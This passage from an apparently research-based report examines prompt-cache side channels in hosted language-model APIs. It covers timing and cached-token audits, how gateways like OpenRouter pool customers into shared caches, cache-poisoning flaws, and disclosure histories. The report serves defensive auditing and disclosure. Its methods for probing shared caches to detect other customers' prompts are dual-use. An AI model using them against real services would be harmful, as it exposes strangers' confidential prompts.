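A non-zero count in the first or last position suggests that the API counts something other than P. On one route to a Grok model, a brand-new prompt showed 162 cached tokens and an unrelated one showed 163, while an exact repeat showed 768. Anyone who looked only at B's request for P could mistake this background count for a leak. The strict test avoids this by requiring both controls to be zero. On a route with a constant background, an auditor would have to measure it first and then look for a clear rise above it.

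A single miss is weak evidence of isolation, since some routes leak only occasionally. Sun and colleagues got a positive result in 2 of 9 valid tests at one relay service and 1 of 8 at another. After five misses in five tests, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate still extends to 52%. If a route leaks in one of eight tests on average and the tests are independent, an auditor needs 23 tests, or 92 requests, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit.

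### Why a shared cache can look isolated

Routing is a common cause of such false negatives, because the attacker's probe may reach a server that has never seen the victim's prompt. Gu and colleagues suspected this at OpenAI's embedding API. In one series of 25 identical requests, only six got fast responses, and the first of those was the tenth request. Those six took 32 to 39 milliseconds, while most of the others took 76 to 127.

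Repeating the victim's request makes a shared cache easier to detect. Suppose there are 20 servers and each request goes to one at random. After one victim request, the probe has a 5% chance of reaching a server that holds the entry. That chance rises to about 23% after 5 requests and about 72% after 25. The timing test needs a lead of about 28 percentage points once it allows for several attempts, so with 1 or 5 victim requests it would usually miss the sharing even if every hit were unmistakably fast.

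In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found a case of cache sharing that was too rare for a timing test to detect. He adapted the design in November and December 2025, using 4,096-token prompts and recording cached-token counts as well as times. On one gateway route to OpenAI, the counts showed hits in only 4.8% of the probes between accounts.

A badly timed probe can also miss sharing. Anthropic makes a cache entry available only after the first response starts, and it counts the entry's lifetime from the start of a request. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, building an entry takes seconds. A probe sent immediately may therefore arrive before the entry is available, and one sent after a long pause may arrive after it has expired.

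The prompt may also be too short to cache. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) lists the minimum lengths as of January 2026 as 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 2,000-token prompt would have been long enough for the first two but too short for Gemini. Anthropic's API returns no error when a prompt is too short, but it reports how many tokens each request wrote to the cache and read from it. If both numbers are zero, the API did not cache the prompt. If B's request writes tokens but reads none, the prompt was long enough to cache but the API found no matching entry.

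Changes in how providers store prefixes have made the 2024 test less reliable. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI by default saves a prefix that runs to the end of the latest eligible message. Two long messages with the same first 95% and different endings therefore don't match, even within one account. An auditor who repeated the 2024 test with default settings could wrongly conclude that the API doesn't cache at all. The auditor can avoid this by sending identical prompts or by marking the end of the shared part as a breakpoint in both requests.

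DeepSeek has a similar rule. A second request with a new ending may miss the cache, but it causes the system to store the shared opening separately, so a third request can hit it. Long prompts can also produce hits at fixed intervals in the text, so the result depends on the prompt's length as well as the order of the requests.

A timing test can miss a cache that is working normally. In the 2024 audit, DeepSeek's API reported cached tokens, so Gu and colleagues knew they were producing cache hits, but response times for hits and misses did not differ significantly. From timing alone, DeepSeek would have appeared to have no cache. They used the reported token counts instead and confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

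Fahey saw something similar when he used OpenAI's API directly with a single account. The counts confirmed caching, but the timing test gave a p-value of 0.13. At Groq, hits were slower on average than misses, at 0.77 seconds against 0.46. A test that checks only for faster hits could overlook this difference.

Sun and colleagues also looked back at 380 of their own response times, 151 from hits and 229 from misses. The AUC for telling hits from misses was 0.518, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Balanced accuracy, the average success rate on hits and misses, was 56.4%. This is weak evidence against timing audits in general, because the responses were not streamed and the data included no randomised TTFT measurements. But it does show that response times collected for another purpose can be almost useless for finding shared caches.

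Even careful measurement of the probe's own TTFT can miss a leak that is detectable from the timing of other requests. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) replayed a trace of real traffic to simulate other tenants on a busy server. For a 1,024-token secret, the probe's own TTFT no longer showed whether the text was in the cache, but the timing of other short requests did. A provider that disguises fast hits might therefore pass a simple timing audit while the cache still leaks.

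Cached-token counts can also miss sharing, because they are primarily billing figures. OpenAI says that eligibility for the cached price doesn't guarantee that a request reuses stored tensors or gets a faster answer. If one account's prompt produces a positive count for another account, that is a leak even if no tensors were reused. But a count of zero rules out only a leak through billing data, so an auditor who wants evidence of isolation should also check response times.

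### Testing without exposing anyone

If an auditor probed a cache for a real company's prompt or a real patient's name, a hit would reveal something private about a stranger, just as an attack would. Gu et al. and Sun et al. avoided this by using their own accounts and made-up text.

An ethical audit should also put little load on the service. Both teams limited each answer to one token in their main tests, which keeps costs low and avoids generating text that nobody will read. The four-request test needs far fewer requests than the timing audit. Sun and colleagues' retained records of their strict OpenRouter tests contain 156 requests, which cost 66 cents in total. If an API reports reliable counts, there is little reason to begin with thousands of timed requests.

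An outsider's accusation is also more credible if the auditor had little room to favor a particular result. Before each final live test, Sun and colleagues fixed the accounts, prompts, schedule, retry rule and stopping condition. They kept every miss and never repeated a test because of its outcome. Gu and colleagues disclosed that one of them had co-founded Together AI, one of the providers they audited, and they applied the same procedure to it as to the others.

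After a provider announces a fix, an auditor can check whether it works by rerunning the test that exposed the leak, with new random text and enough repetitions to catch an occasional cache hit. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models and found that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

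Neither method shows whether anyone has exploited a leak or how many customers it affects. Both tests use text that the auditor already has, so they can prove a membership leak, but not that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown prompt. A clean result covers only the tested accounts, model and route during the test, and a provider can change its routing or cache rules the next day without telling anyone. Only the provider can inspect its cache keys and confirm that every request includes the right customer's identity.

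## What isolation do providers promise, and how do gateways undo it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that different organisations never share a prompt cache. The promise covers a provider's own customers, but someone who buys access through a gateway is the gateway's customer. Many gateways send all their customers' requests to the provider under one account, so the provider treats these unrelated customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

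### Documented sharing scopes

The table shows the documented scopes as of late 2026. The Gemini entry comes from Sun and colleagues, who read Google's documentation in August.

| Service | Who can share cache entries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API | one organisation, within one processing region |
| Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | one workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud (Google-managed) | one organisation |
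| Gemini API | one project |

Isolation for the same model can therefore differ between platforms. Suppose a hospital group gives each of its hospitals a separate workspace. On the Claude API, the hospitals have separate caches. If the group moves to Amazon Bedrock with the same model and prompts, they all share one cache. Anthropic also offers a version on Google Cloud that it manages itself. In its caching guide, Anthropic promises separation between organisations there but doesn't mention workspaces.

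An OpenAI organisation can divide its work into projects, but a project does not get its own cache, so two teams with separate projects and API keys can still hit each other's cached entries.

Fahey says that Groq and Fireworks, which both host open-weight models, document organisation-level isolation. The best evidence on DeepSeek is still from 2024, when Gu and colleagues found per-user caching.

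### Why OpenAI's cache key is not an access control

A deployer or gateway that serves many people from one OpenAI organisation can add a `prompt_cache_key` to each request. The key is a short string the caller chooses, such as a customer number. It resembles the cache salt in vLLM, but OpenAI introduced it for a different purpose.

The original purpose was to help a request reach the machine that held its prefix. OpenAI's *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, an early forum post, explains that the company chose a machine by organisation and a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens. Above about 15 requests per minute, traffic spilled over to more machines. An extra value in the request helped keep related prompts together, and OpenAI later recommended `prompt_cache_key` for this.

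A routing hint separates customers only by chance. Two customers with different keys will often reach different machines and miss each other's entries, but if they reach the same machine, the hint doesn't stop one from matching the other's prefix. Fahey objects that these collisions remain possible because the number of servers is finite. A cache salt, by contrast, keeps customers apart even on the same machine.

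OpenAI has since given the key a larger role. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues found that the documentation still described it as influencing routing and hit rates. OpenAI now says that the key "separates cache reuse between groups of requests". On GPT-5.6 and later models, routing no longer depends on the key, and its stated purpose is to keep "cache accounting" separate for each customer, which also helps against cache-hit probing.

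This is an improvement for deployers, but it falls short of an access control because the caller chooses the key and OpenAI describes no check on who may use it. Sun and colleagues tested this through a gateway connected to OpenAI. When one customer copied another's key, its requests hit the other's cache entries in all three trials. When the gateway replaced customers' keys with its own, there were no hits between customers in three trials, though the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate extends to 71%.

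The key may also hide the cached-token count without hiding the difference in speed. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* explains that a changed key can produce a reported miss "without a physical cache miss". This suggests that the server sometimes reuses the stored tensors, and so answers faster, while reporting that it reused nothing. OpenAI doesn't say whether this can happen between two customers with different keys, but a timing test with two keys in one organisation would show whether it can.

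### How a gateway turns strangers into colleagues

The clinic from the earlier example buys model access from a gateway, and so does a stranger. Each has a separate gateway account, key and bill. When either sends a prompt, the gateway checks the sender's key, removes it and forwards the prompt under the gateway's own provider credential. The provider sees both customers' requests as coming from one organisation and correctly applies its rule that members of an organisation may share cache entries. The stranger can therefore run a membership test on the clinic's prompts.

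Many people are in this position. OpenRouter, the best-known gateway of this type, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month.

Fahey tested OpenRouter between 12 November and 8 December 2025. He used one model at each of three providers: GPT-4o mini at OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b at Groq and Qwen3-8B at Fireworks. For each provider he compared three routes:

- direct access, with the provider's own API keys
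- OpenRouter's default mode, in which OpenRouter uses its own provider credentials
- OpenRouter's bring-your-own-key (BYOK) mode, in which each customer supplies a provider credential

He tested each route once with a single account and once with two accounts, which makes six scenarios per provider. Every scenario had 250 pairs of one expected miss and one possible hit. The probe shared its first 3,891 tokens with the victim's prompt and differed in the last 205. The results between accounts were:

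| Provider | Direct | OpenRouter default | OpenRouter BYOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | no sharing detected | hits in all responses that reported a count | no sharing detected |
| Fireworks | no sharing detected | faster responses, p = 4.1 × 10^-15 | no sharing detected |
| OpenAI | no sharing detected | hits in 4.8% of probes | no sharing detected |

The direct tests suggest that the providers kept their promises. The lowest p-value between accounts was 0.0083, at Groq, far above the threshold of 10^-8, and no provider reported cached tokens across accounts. Fireworks shared its cache globally when Gu and colleagues tested it in 2024, but has apparently fixed that leak since.

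In default mode, the Groq result is the clearest because it comes from reported counts. Timing alone would not have detected it, since the p-value of 0.0017 did not pass the strict threshold. The Fireworks result depends on timing. Possible hits averaged 386 milliseconds and misses 428, which is a small difference, but with 250 pairs the two sets differed enough to pass the threshold easily.

OpenAI's 4.8% rate is about 12 hits in 250 probes. Fahey had decided to count a route as sharing only if more than half of the probes produced hits, so by his own rule this result was negative. He reasonably reported it as a leak anyway, because random prompts of this length don't match by accident. The rule was designed to detect whether caching works, and a leak between customers can matter at a much lower rate. Poor caching doesn't explain the low rate, since more than half of the probes produced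 hits in the single-account test on the same route. Something prevented the two accounts from sharing cached prompts most of the time, perhaps OpenAI's routing or a choice among several OpenRouter credentials, but the test couldn't identify the cause.

### What the shared credential does and does not explain

Fahey concluded that OpenRouter's shared credentials caused the leak, because it disappeared in BYOK mode. This is probably right, but switching to BYOK may also change the capacity, schedule or route that requests use, and any of these changes could prevent two customers from sharing a cache.

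Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with the four-request test. On one OpenRouter route, default mode produced hits between accounts in all five trials, and BYOK produced none in five. Each BYOK customer could still hit their own entries, so caching was working. The BYOK result also rules out the possibility that the provider shared one cache among all its customers, because such a cache would have leaked in both modes.

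They then changed one component at a time. In some tests, they sent requests directly to a provider they call Provider A and varied the account and a label in the request that marks a group of cache entries. In others, they sent requests through gateways.

| What the two customers had in common | Hits between them |
|---|---|
| same provider account, same label | 5 of 5 |
| same provider account, different labels | 0 of 5 |
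| different provider accounts, same label | 0 of 5 |
| gateway with two keys picked the same key for both | 3 of 3 |
| gateway with two keys picked different keys | 0 of 3 |

The first three rows come from a randomised experiment. If the account and label made no difference, a split as clean as five against none would have a 0.008 probability of occurring by chance. The tests of the two-key pool are weaker evidence because the gateway picked the key and the researchers only recorded which one it used. Both sets of results fit the explanation that customers share a cache when their requests reach the provider with the same identity.

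That identity can be lost anywhere along the route. In one version of the gateway Sub2API, the code for Grok models gave each customer a separate label, so their caches were separate. The code for generic OpenAI-style requests forwarded whatever label the caller supplied, so two callers with the same label shared cache entries. Calling Sub2API as a whole safe or unsafe would therefore be misleading.

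Gateways can also forward requests to other gateways. Sun and colleagues tested such a chain and found that even when the first gateway passed on the customer's identity, the leak remained if the second replaced that identity with its own. The leak disappeared when the second gateway also passed the identity on. They ran each version only once against a real provider, although a local replay with five further prompts confirmed which identity each gateway forwarded.

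### Why the default settings pool customers

Many companies run their own open-source gateway to manage access to several providers. Sun and colleagues examined the code of six such projects and ran five of them. None of the five used the customer's identity to choose a provider credential.

| Gateway | How it chooses a credential by default |
|---|---|
| NewAPI | at random for each request |
| uni-api | each credential in turn |
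| MetaAPI | at random, with weights |
| LiteLLM | at random |
| Sub2API | by session, model and group, or at random if these are missing |

To confirm that this matters, they gave two customers of each gateway the same provider credential. All five gateways leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A recorder between the gateway and the provider showed that the gateways forwarded every request rather than returning saved answers. With Anthropic, the leak affects only requests that ask for caching, because the Claude API doesn't cache prompts by default.

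With the default settings, buying more credentials to reduce the risk can spread a customer's data to more caches. Suppose a gateway picks at random among four credentials, each with its own cache. After one request, a given cache has a 25% chance of holding the customer's prompt. If the customer sends ten requests with the same opening within the cache's lifetime, the chance that a given cache holds that opening rises to about 94%, and an attacker can find it through almost any of the credentials.

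All five projects let an operator reserve a credential for one customer, but the operator has to set this up for each customer and stop the gateway from falling back on someone else's credential after an error. NewAPI, for example, moves to lower-priority credentials when it retries a request, so a separation based on priority fails at the first retry. Sun and colleagues made a mistake of this kind in a pilot configuration for MetaAPI, where a broad rule about models overrode the narrower rule meant to isolate a customer.

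A deployer can't always fix the problem by sending its own cache key. LiteLLM dropped the key on both OpenAI-style interfaces the researchers tested, so two customers who set different keys still shared cache entries.

Gemini was the exception in these tests, as its automatic cache produced no hits between customers in any valid trial. Google also offers a cache that customers create explicitly and refer to by name, but four of the five gateways rejected the request to create one. The fifth, LiteLLM, forwarded it only after the operator granted permission. These results may change as the gateways add features.

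### How much of OpenRouter is affected?

Sun and colleagues also tried to measure how common the leak was on OpenRouter. They took the daily rankings of its 50 busiest models from 26 July to 1 August 2026 and kept the 28 closed chat models that qualified for the test. They chose the models before seeing any results, so they couldn't favour ones that leaked.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| at least one route with hits between accounts | 12 |
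| no hits on the tested route | 1 |
| inconclusive | 11 |
| not tested | 4 |

Only 13 of the 28 models gave a clear result, and 12 of those leaked on at least one route, so the other 16 cannot be assumed safe. The 11 inconclusive models failed one of the test's controls.

The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28 models and 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These percentages don't measure the share of traffic exposed, because a popular model may leak on one route and not on another, and OpenRouter doesn't publish how much traffic each route carries. The researchers also used a single pair of accounts, and another pair might have been routed through different credentials. They ran the BYOK comparison on only one route, so they can't determine for every model whether OpenRouter or the provider merged the accounts.

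The problem extends beyond OpenRouter. The researchers found four independent services running NewAPI or Sub2API, and three of them leaked, two only occasionally. Two other services, whose software they couldn't identify, leaked in both directions.

### There are not enough separate caches

A gateway may be unable to isolate every customer even if its operator tries, because isolation requires one provider-enforced cache per customer and providers limit how many caches a gateway can have.

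OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a customer can't create additional organisations without asking OpenAI. All API keys within an organisation share the same cache. Anthropic's own API separates caches by workspace. Software can create workspaces automatically, but an organisation can have at most 100, so a gateway with 101 customers and a single Anthropic organisation must put at least two of them in the same workspace, where they share a cache. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, each organisation gets only one cache.

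Spreading customers across workspaces still reduces the risk. If a gateway divides 1,000 customers evenly among 100 workspaces, each workspace holds 10 customers and so contains 45 pairs:

```
pairs that share a cache:   100 x 45        = 4,500
all possible pairs:         1,000 x 999 / 2 = 499,500
chance for a random pair:   4,500 / 499,500 = 0.9%
```

With a single workspace, every pair of accounts would share a cache. The 0.9% risk is for one random stranger, but an attacker can open many accounts. If the gateway assigns new accounts at random, opening 100 gives an attacker about a 63% chance of sharing a particular victim's workspace. Smaller groups also make it easier to guess whose prompt caused a cache hit.

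BYOK avoids the shortage because each customer brings their own organisation or workspace. In exchange, customers lose some of the convenience and pricing that made the gateway attractive. BYOK also protects them only while the gateway uses their credential, so a retry under the gateway's own credential would put the prompt in the shared cache.

Some gateways resell access from consumer subscriptions rather than API accounts. Sub2API describes itself as a tool for distributing subscription quotas and warns that this may break the providers' terms. These subscriptions have no workspaces or projects, so everyone using the same subscription shares its cache, and the operator has no setting to separate them.

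### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI has made the most relevant change by giving `prompt_cache_key` its new role. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a caching dashboard in August 2026, a diagnostics tool in September and longer cache lifetimes in October, but its entries up to early November don't mention the key. A gateway operator who relies on the changelog could easily miss the change.

Longer cache lifetimes save money, but where strangers share a cache, they also give an attacker more time to find an entry. Since 29 May 2026, OpenAI has by default kept cache entries for up to 24 hours on models that support it, unless the organisation has a zero-data-retention agreement. The previous default was an in-memory cache that usually dropped an entry after five to ten minutes without use. The 12-hour option for newer models followed in October.

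Tests by Sun and colleagues show that OpenRouter still had the leak in the summer of 2026, more than half a year after Fahey reported it to the company. It is unclear whether OpenRouter has separated its customers since then. OpenRouter now remembers which provider served a customer's conversation and sends later requests to the same one, so that the customer keeps getting cache hits. A customer can control this with a session ID, and if there is none, OpenRouter uses the `prompt_cache_key`. However, this only decides which provider receives a request, so two customers sent to the same provider under the same credential can still share a cache.

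Customers who choose OpenRouter's zero-data-retention option may still be in a shared cache. *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* (Clark, 2025) sets out the company's view that temporarily stored KV tensors don't count as retained data. Providers with automatic caching can therefore qualify for the option. Clark's argument is about whether anyone could recover a prompt from the stored tensors, but a membership test needs only a sign that the tensors exist.

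### Who is responsible?

Fahey calls this a gap in shared responsibility. The providers isolate organisations as promised and have no obvious reason to suspect that two requests from one organisation come from unrelated users. The gateway forwards requests and may not know how each provider's cache works. Each can therefore assume the other has dealt with the problem.

The gateway bears more responsibility in the short term. It knows who its customers are, chooses the credential, and sells them separate accounts that look like separate security boundaries. Gateways have less excuse for not knowing about cache sharing than they did in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish their sharing scopes and a gateway can cheaply test its own routes with two accounts. Although separate caches are in short supply, a gateway should still tell customers that they share one and recommend bring-your-own-key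 (BYOK) access for sensitive prompts.

But gateways can't solve the problem without the providers. Sun and colleagues found that no provider they measured offered API customers a cache label guaranteed to keep entries apart. vLLM's cache salt shows that the technology exists. Providers also know that some of their customers resell access. OpenAI's terms allow a customer to build a product on the API and offer it to others, so it's hard to argue that the people within an organisation always trust each other.

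A provider can't isolate a gateway's customers on its own either, because it can't tell them apart. The workable division is for the provider to enforce isolation by label, and for the gateway to derive each label from the customer's login and keep it attached through every retry and intermediate service. OpenAI's new use of `prompt_cache_key` partly does this. Gateways also have less excuse for sending all their OpenAI traffic without separate keys now that OpenAI recommends using them.

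## What happened when researchers reported these flaws?

Researchers have reported cache-sharing flaws to commercial providers, open-source projects and a gateway, with very different results. At least five of the eight providers that Gu and colleagues contacted in 2024 made changes. vLLM published a CVE record and added a protection that is off by default. OpenRouter asked to see the code behind a report, then stopped replying. It still had the leak the following summer.

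### Eight providers and a 60-day wait

Gu and colleagues finished their audit in early October 2024 and, by the end of the month, wrote to all eight providers where they had detected caching. All of these except Anthropic shared a cache globally. The eight providers had 60 days to respond before publication. Together AI, which one of the researchers had co-founded, learned nothing about the results until they were public.

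The researchers waited longer than the 60 days they had promised. The paper cites a Fireworks web page archived on 18 January 2025, so it came out at least eleven weeks after the notices. The embargo kept the list of affected providers private, but the attack was already public. Song and colleagues had described it in September 2024, and Zheng and colleagues described it in November, during the 60 days.

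*Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier write-up by Gu, mentions "multiple providers" that made changes during the wait. The final paper reports at least five. Its examples of changes include turning off sharing between organisations and updating the documentation, but only turning off sharing stops the leak. The paper doesn't specify how many providers made each change.

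Gu and colleagues name only one fix, to OpenAI's embedding API. Azure offered the same embedding model with the same leak, but they don't say whether Microsoft fixed it. The outcome is unknown for up to three of the seven providers with global cache sharing. Fahey later wrote that most providers had moved to separate caches for each account or organisation, but he tested only three providers himself.

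Gu and colleagues don't mention any provider notifying its customers. Updated documentation helps people who read it afterwards, but not a company that sent confidential prompts in September 2024 assuming its cache was private. The providers may have thought a notice was unnecessary because nobody had shown that a real attacker had used the leak.

The researchers did not count cache sharing within the same organisation as a vulnerability at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies documented it. This rule is sensible for a company that manages its own account, since it can read the documentation and give sensitive teams a separate organisation. It works less well for people who don't know which organisation their prompts go through. The OpenRouter leak that Fahey reported a year later came from this documented behaviour.

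### How vLLM's leak became a CVE

The report to vLLM came from people who introduced themselves only as "a security research group". vLLM published their letter as its advisory, complete with the greeting "Dear vLLM Team" and a compliment on the engine's design. It doesn't give their names or the date they wrote, so the full length of the wait is unclear. The later steps have dates:

- On 24 April 2025, GitHub reserved the identifier CVE-2025-46570, according to MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025).
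- On 28 May, 34 days later, the advisory entered GitHub's public database and listed version 0.9.0 as fixed.
- On 29 May, the CVE record itself became public. About half an hour later, the software company Red Hat opened its own entry, *CVE-2025-46570 vllm* (2025), and rated the flaw low. An hour after that, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

Little about the flaw was still secret during those 34 days. Zheng and colleagues had published an attack on vLLM six months earlier. In the public proposal behind the fix, vLLM contributors also explained that an attacker could guess popular inputs and measure the response time. They cited *Leaking Secrets from Prefix Caches* as the demonstration, so the letter may not have prompted the fix.

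The letter's main evidence is a timing test on vLLM 0.5.1, with a Llama 2 model of 70 billion parameters on one A100. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, reproduces the results:

| Shared prefix | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.571 |
| 8 tokens | 0.99 |

An attacker does only slightly better than a coin toss at 0.571 and is almost always right at 0.99. The letter still says 0.571 is enough to "reasonably distinguish" hits from misses.

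Neither number describes a normal vLLM server, because the group had set the block size to two tokens instead of the default 16. With the default, eight matching tokens wouldn't produce a hit. The one-token result is odd even in their setup, because one token doesn't fill a block of two. The test does show that an observer close to the server can detect the reuse of a few tokens.

### Does a score of 2.6 fit?

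The CVE record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low. The score assumes an attacker who can reach the service over a network with an ordinary account. It also assumes that the attack is complex, that a victim has to take part, and that only a little confidential information leaks. In CVSS 3.1, each of these judgments has a fixed weight:

```
exploitability = 8.22 x 0.85 (network) x 0.44 (high complexity)
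                 x 0.62 (ordinary account) x 0.62 (victim takes part)
               = 1.18
impact         = 6.42 x 0.22 (low confidentiality loss) = 1.41
score          = 1.18 + 1.41 = 2.59, rounded up to 2.6
```

Two of these judgments fit poorly when prompts follow a known template. In the earlier example of the bank, checking a known account number takes one request, which is hardly complex if the signal is clear. Nobody has to trick the bank's staff into anything either, because the software sends such prompts all day. Changing the assumptions one at a time raises the score:

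| Assumptions | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| as published | 2.6 | low |
| the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual | 3.1 | low |
| the attacker also knows the template and gets a clear signal | 4.3 | medium |
| the mere presence of the text is also seriously damaging | 6.5 | medium |

A CVSS score of 2.6 seems about right for a service where people type free text, but 4.3 is more realistic for the bank. A score of 6.5 would make sense only for somewhere like a clinic whose prompts contain patients' names, where a single cache hit could reveal that someone is being treated. A published CVSS score describes a flaw in general. Operators are supposed to adjust it to their own systems, and those with templated prompts have good reason to.

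Other organisations have not raised the rating. NVD's *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives no score of its own under the newer CVSS 4.0. Cybersecurity Help's *Information Exposure Through Timing Discrepancy in vLLM* (2026) gives the flaw a low overall rating under CVSS 4.0. It also rates the attack's complexity as low, but this does not necessarily contradict the original score, because CVSS 4.0 moves some of the old complexity rating into a separate field for preconditions, which Cybersecurity Help marks as present.

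### Upgrading doesn't close the leak

An operator who installs vLLM 0.9.0 or later and changes nothing else is still exposed, because the fix only adds an optional cache salt. vLLM contributors presented this option as a flexible way to choose who shares a cache, from a single user to a whole group.

Almost a year after the advisory, the blogger obormot (2026) tested this in *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, running vLLM 0.19.1 on a rented graphics processor and deliberately leaving the salt out. One program simulated a customer with a secret system prompt of 619 tokens, and another tried five candidate prompts, once each. The correct prompt took 76 milliseconds, while the four wrong ones took 133 to 136. The experiment was small and used a 3-billion-parameter model on a lightly loaded server, so the exact times won't carry over to a large provider. But it shows that the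 leak was still present in a version that the CVE record lists as safe.

That listing could mislead operators. The OSV entry marks every release before 0.9.0 as affected and 0.9.0 as fixed, but neither it nor the CVE record includes the requirement that someone set a salt. Security scanners commonly compare installed versions with such lists, so an operator could upgrade, get a clean scan and still share one cache among all its customers.

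vLLM's choice of default is understandable. Many organisations run the engine only for themselves, and a compulsory salt would cost them speed for no benefit. But it leaves the decision to whoever runs the service, and they decide differently. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning company that also hosts models, says requests with identical prefixes may share a cache by default. Customers who want separation have to set a salt themselves. T-Systems' *Prefix caching* describes the opposite default at a German IT company, where only requests with the same API key share a cache and customers can choose to widen the group.

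Weights & Biases explained its default only after a customer raised concerns about security on shared infrastructure. In response, corbt (2026) proposed the documentation page on 26 March 2026, ten months after the vLLM advisory. The advisory, or at least the proposal behind the fix, had a clearer effect on other software developers. In August 2025, chang-l (2025) cited that proposal when adding the same kind of salt to an NVIDIA serving engine, and said the aim was to prevent prompt theft.

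obormot didn't report the result to anyone before publishing. The post argues that formal disclosure was unnecessary because earlier papers, including PromptPeek and InputSnatch, had already made the attack public. It offers readers a tool to test their own provider with two accounts. This is a fair argument for a test on the author's own machines. It would be weaker if the post had named a commercial service that was leaking at the time. Cybersecurity Help's entry, dated six days after the post, still lists no public exploit.

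### OpenRouter asked for the code and went quiet

Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025, two days into his tests, and followed up on 12 December with a draft of the paper. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code repository, which was private at the time. He sent an invitation and heard nothing more.

Fahey doesn't mention setting a deadline. His paper appeared at a workshop on 21 May 2026, 188 days after the first message and more than three times the wait that Gu and colleagues had promised. It named OpenRouter, and he released his code and raw timings.

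OpenRouter may not have received the invitation, or its engineers may have been working on the problem without replying to him. But Sun and colleagues still found the leak about two months after the workshop, so any work OpenRouter had done by then had not fixed it. Neither paper mentions a warning to OpenRouter's customers.

OpenRouter also had a harder problem than the providers in 2024, because it couldn't separate all its customers without the providers' help. That could explain a slow fix, but it wouldn't explain why OpenRouter stayed silent.

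In his account of the disclosure, Fahey doesn't mention any contact with OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks, the three providers behind the routes he tested. They had kept their promises about isolation, so he had no violation to report to them. But he mainly recommended that providers enforce a separate cache for each of a gateway's customers, and the providers may have learned of this recommendation only from the published paper.

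### Publishing before disclosure has finished

Sun and colleagues published in August 2026 while some of their reports were still open. They named OpenRouter and the open-source gateways whose code they had examined, but referred to the independent relay services by codes such as N1 and S2 to "protect ongoing disclosure". They also used codes for three model providers they had tested directly. In the technical sections and appendices, they don't state when each service received a report or how it replied.

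Coded names protect a service's customers from attackers who would otherwise use the paper as a list of targets, but they also keep those customers from learning that their service leaks. This does less harm than it would for most flaws, because a customer with two accounts can check for the leak by running the four-request test for a few cents. However, only customers who have heard of the problem would know to run it.

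Sun and colleagues say there may be nobody suitable to report to when a gateway resells access from consumer subscriptions, because the gateway's operators cannot fix the leak. If researchers reported it to the company behind the subscription, the company would probably close the account, since this kind of resale is outside its terms of service. That would stop the leak but also cut off the customers the report was meant to protect.

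Sun and colleagues found no promise in the open-source gateways' documentation that each customer gets a separate cache, so a maintainer could answer that the software works as designed and that the operator is responsible for assigning credentials. Gu and colleagues would not have counted sharing that a provider had documented, but the gateways' documentation doesn't warn about sharing either. It is then more useful to ask what customers reasonably expect when they buy separate accounts.

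### Reports about poisoned caches

Wu, Ying and colleagues got a better response when they reported flaws that let an attacker make a cache return the wrong data. They contacted seven open-source projects: vLLM, SGLang, GPTCache, AIBrix, rtp-llm, LMDeploy and OpenPPL. All except OpenPPL confirmed the problems. The reports led to three CVE IDs, and vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache had adopted fixes by the time the paper was written.

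The researchers sent GPTCache a patch that uses a language model to check a stored answer before returning it, and the project accepted the patch. For images, vLLM changed how it prepares the data for hashing, so the cache no longer treats two pictures with different dimensions as identical. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM then adopted the same method. At the time of writing, the researchers were still contacting other projects that identified images in the unsafe way.

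As with the timing leak, some of these fixes are optional, so an operator who has the fixed version isn't necessarily protected. vLLM first let operators add random numbers to its hashes, and later offered a secure hash function as a setting. GPTCache's filter runs only if the user sets it up.

The paper leaves out the three CVE IDs to preserve anonymity during peer review. The published version still omits them, months after anonymity was no longer needed. Operators who want to check whether they have the right patches must work out which public advisories match the paper.

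The vulnerability database VulDB accepted at least one report about AIBrix within six days. In *Submit #509958*, filed on 27 February 2025, kexinoh (2025) reported that an attacker could predict the hashes in AIBrix 0.2.0 and pollute its prefix cache. The submission already linked to a public issue and a proposed fix in the project's tracker. The flaw resembles those in the NDSS paper, but it isn't clear whether the same people reported it.

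### Why the responses differed

The largest comparable disclosure concerns another side channel. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its network packets. The researchers reported the attack to 28 providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

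| Reported by | Recipients | Response | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 8 providers | at least 5 made changes | OpenAI's embedding API fixed |
| unnamed group | vLLM | public advisory and CVE | optional salt |
| Fahey | OpenRouter | one request for code, then silence | leak still present in summer 2026 |
| Wu, Ying and colleagues | 7 open-source projects | 6 confirmed | 3 adopted fixes |
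| *Whisper Leak* | 28 providers | mixed | 4 named providers deployed fixes |

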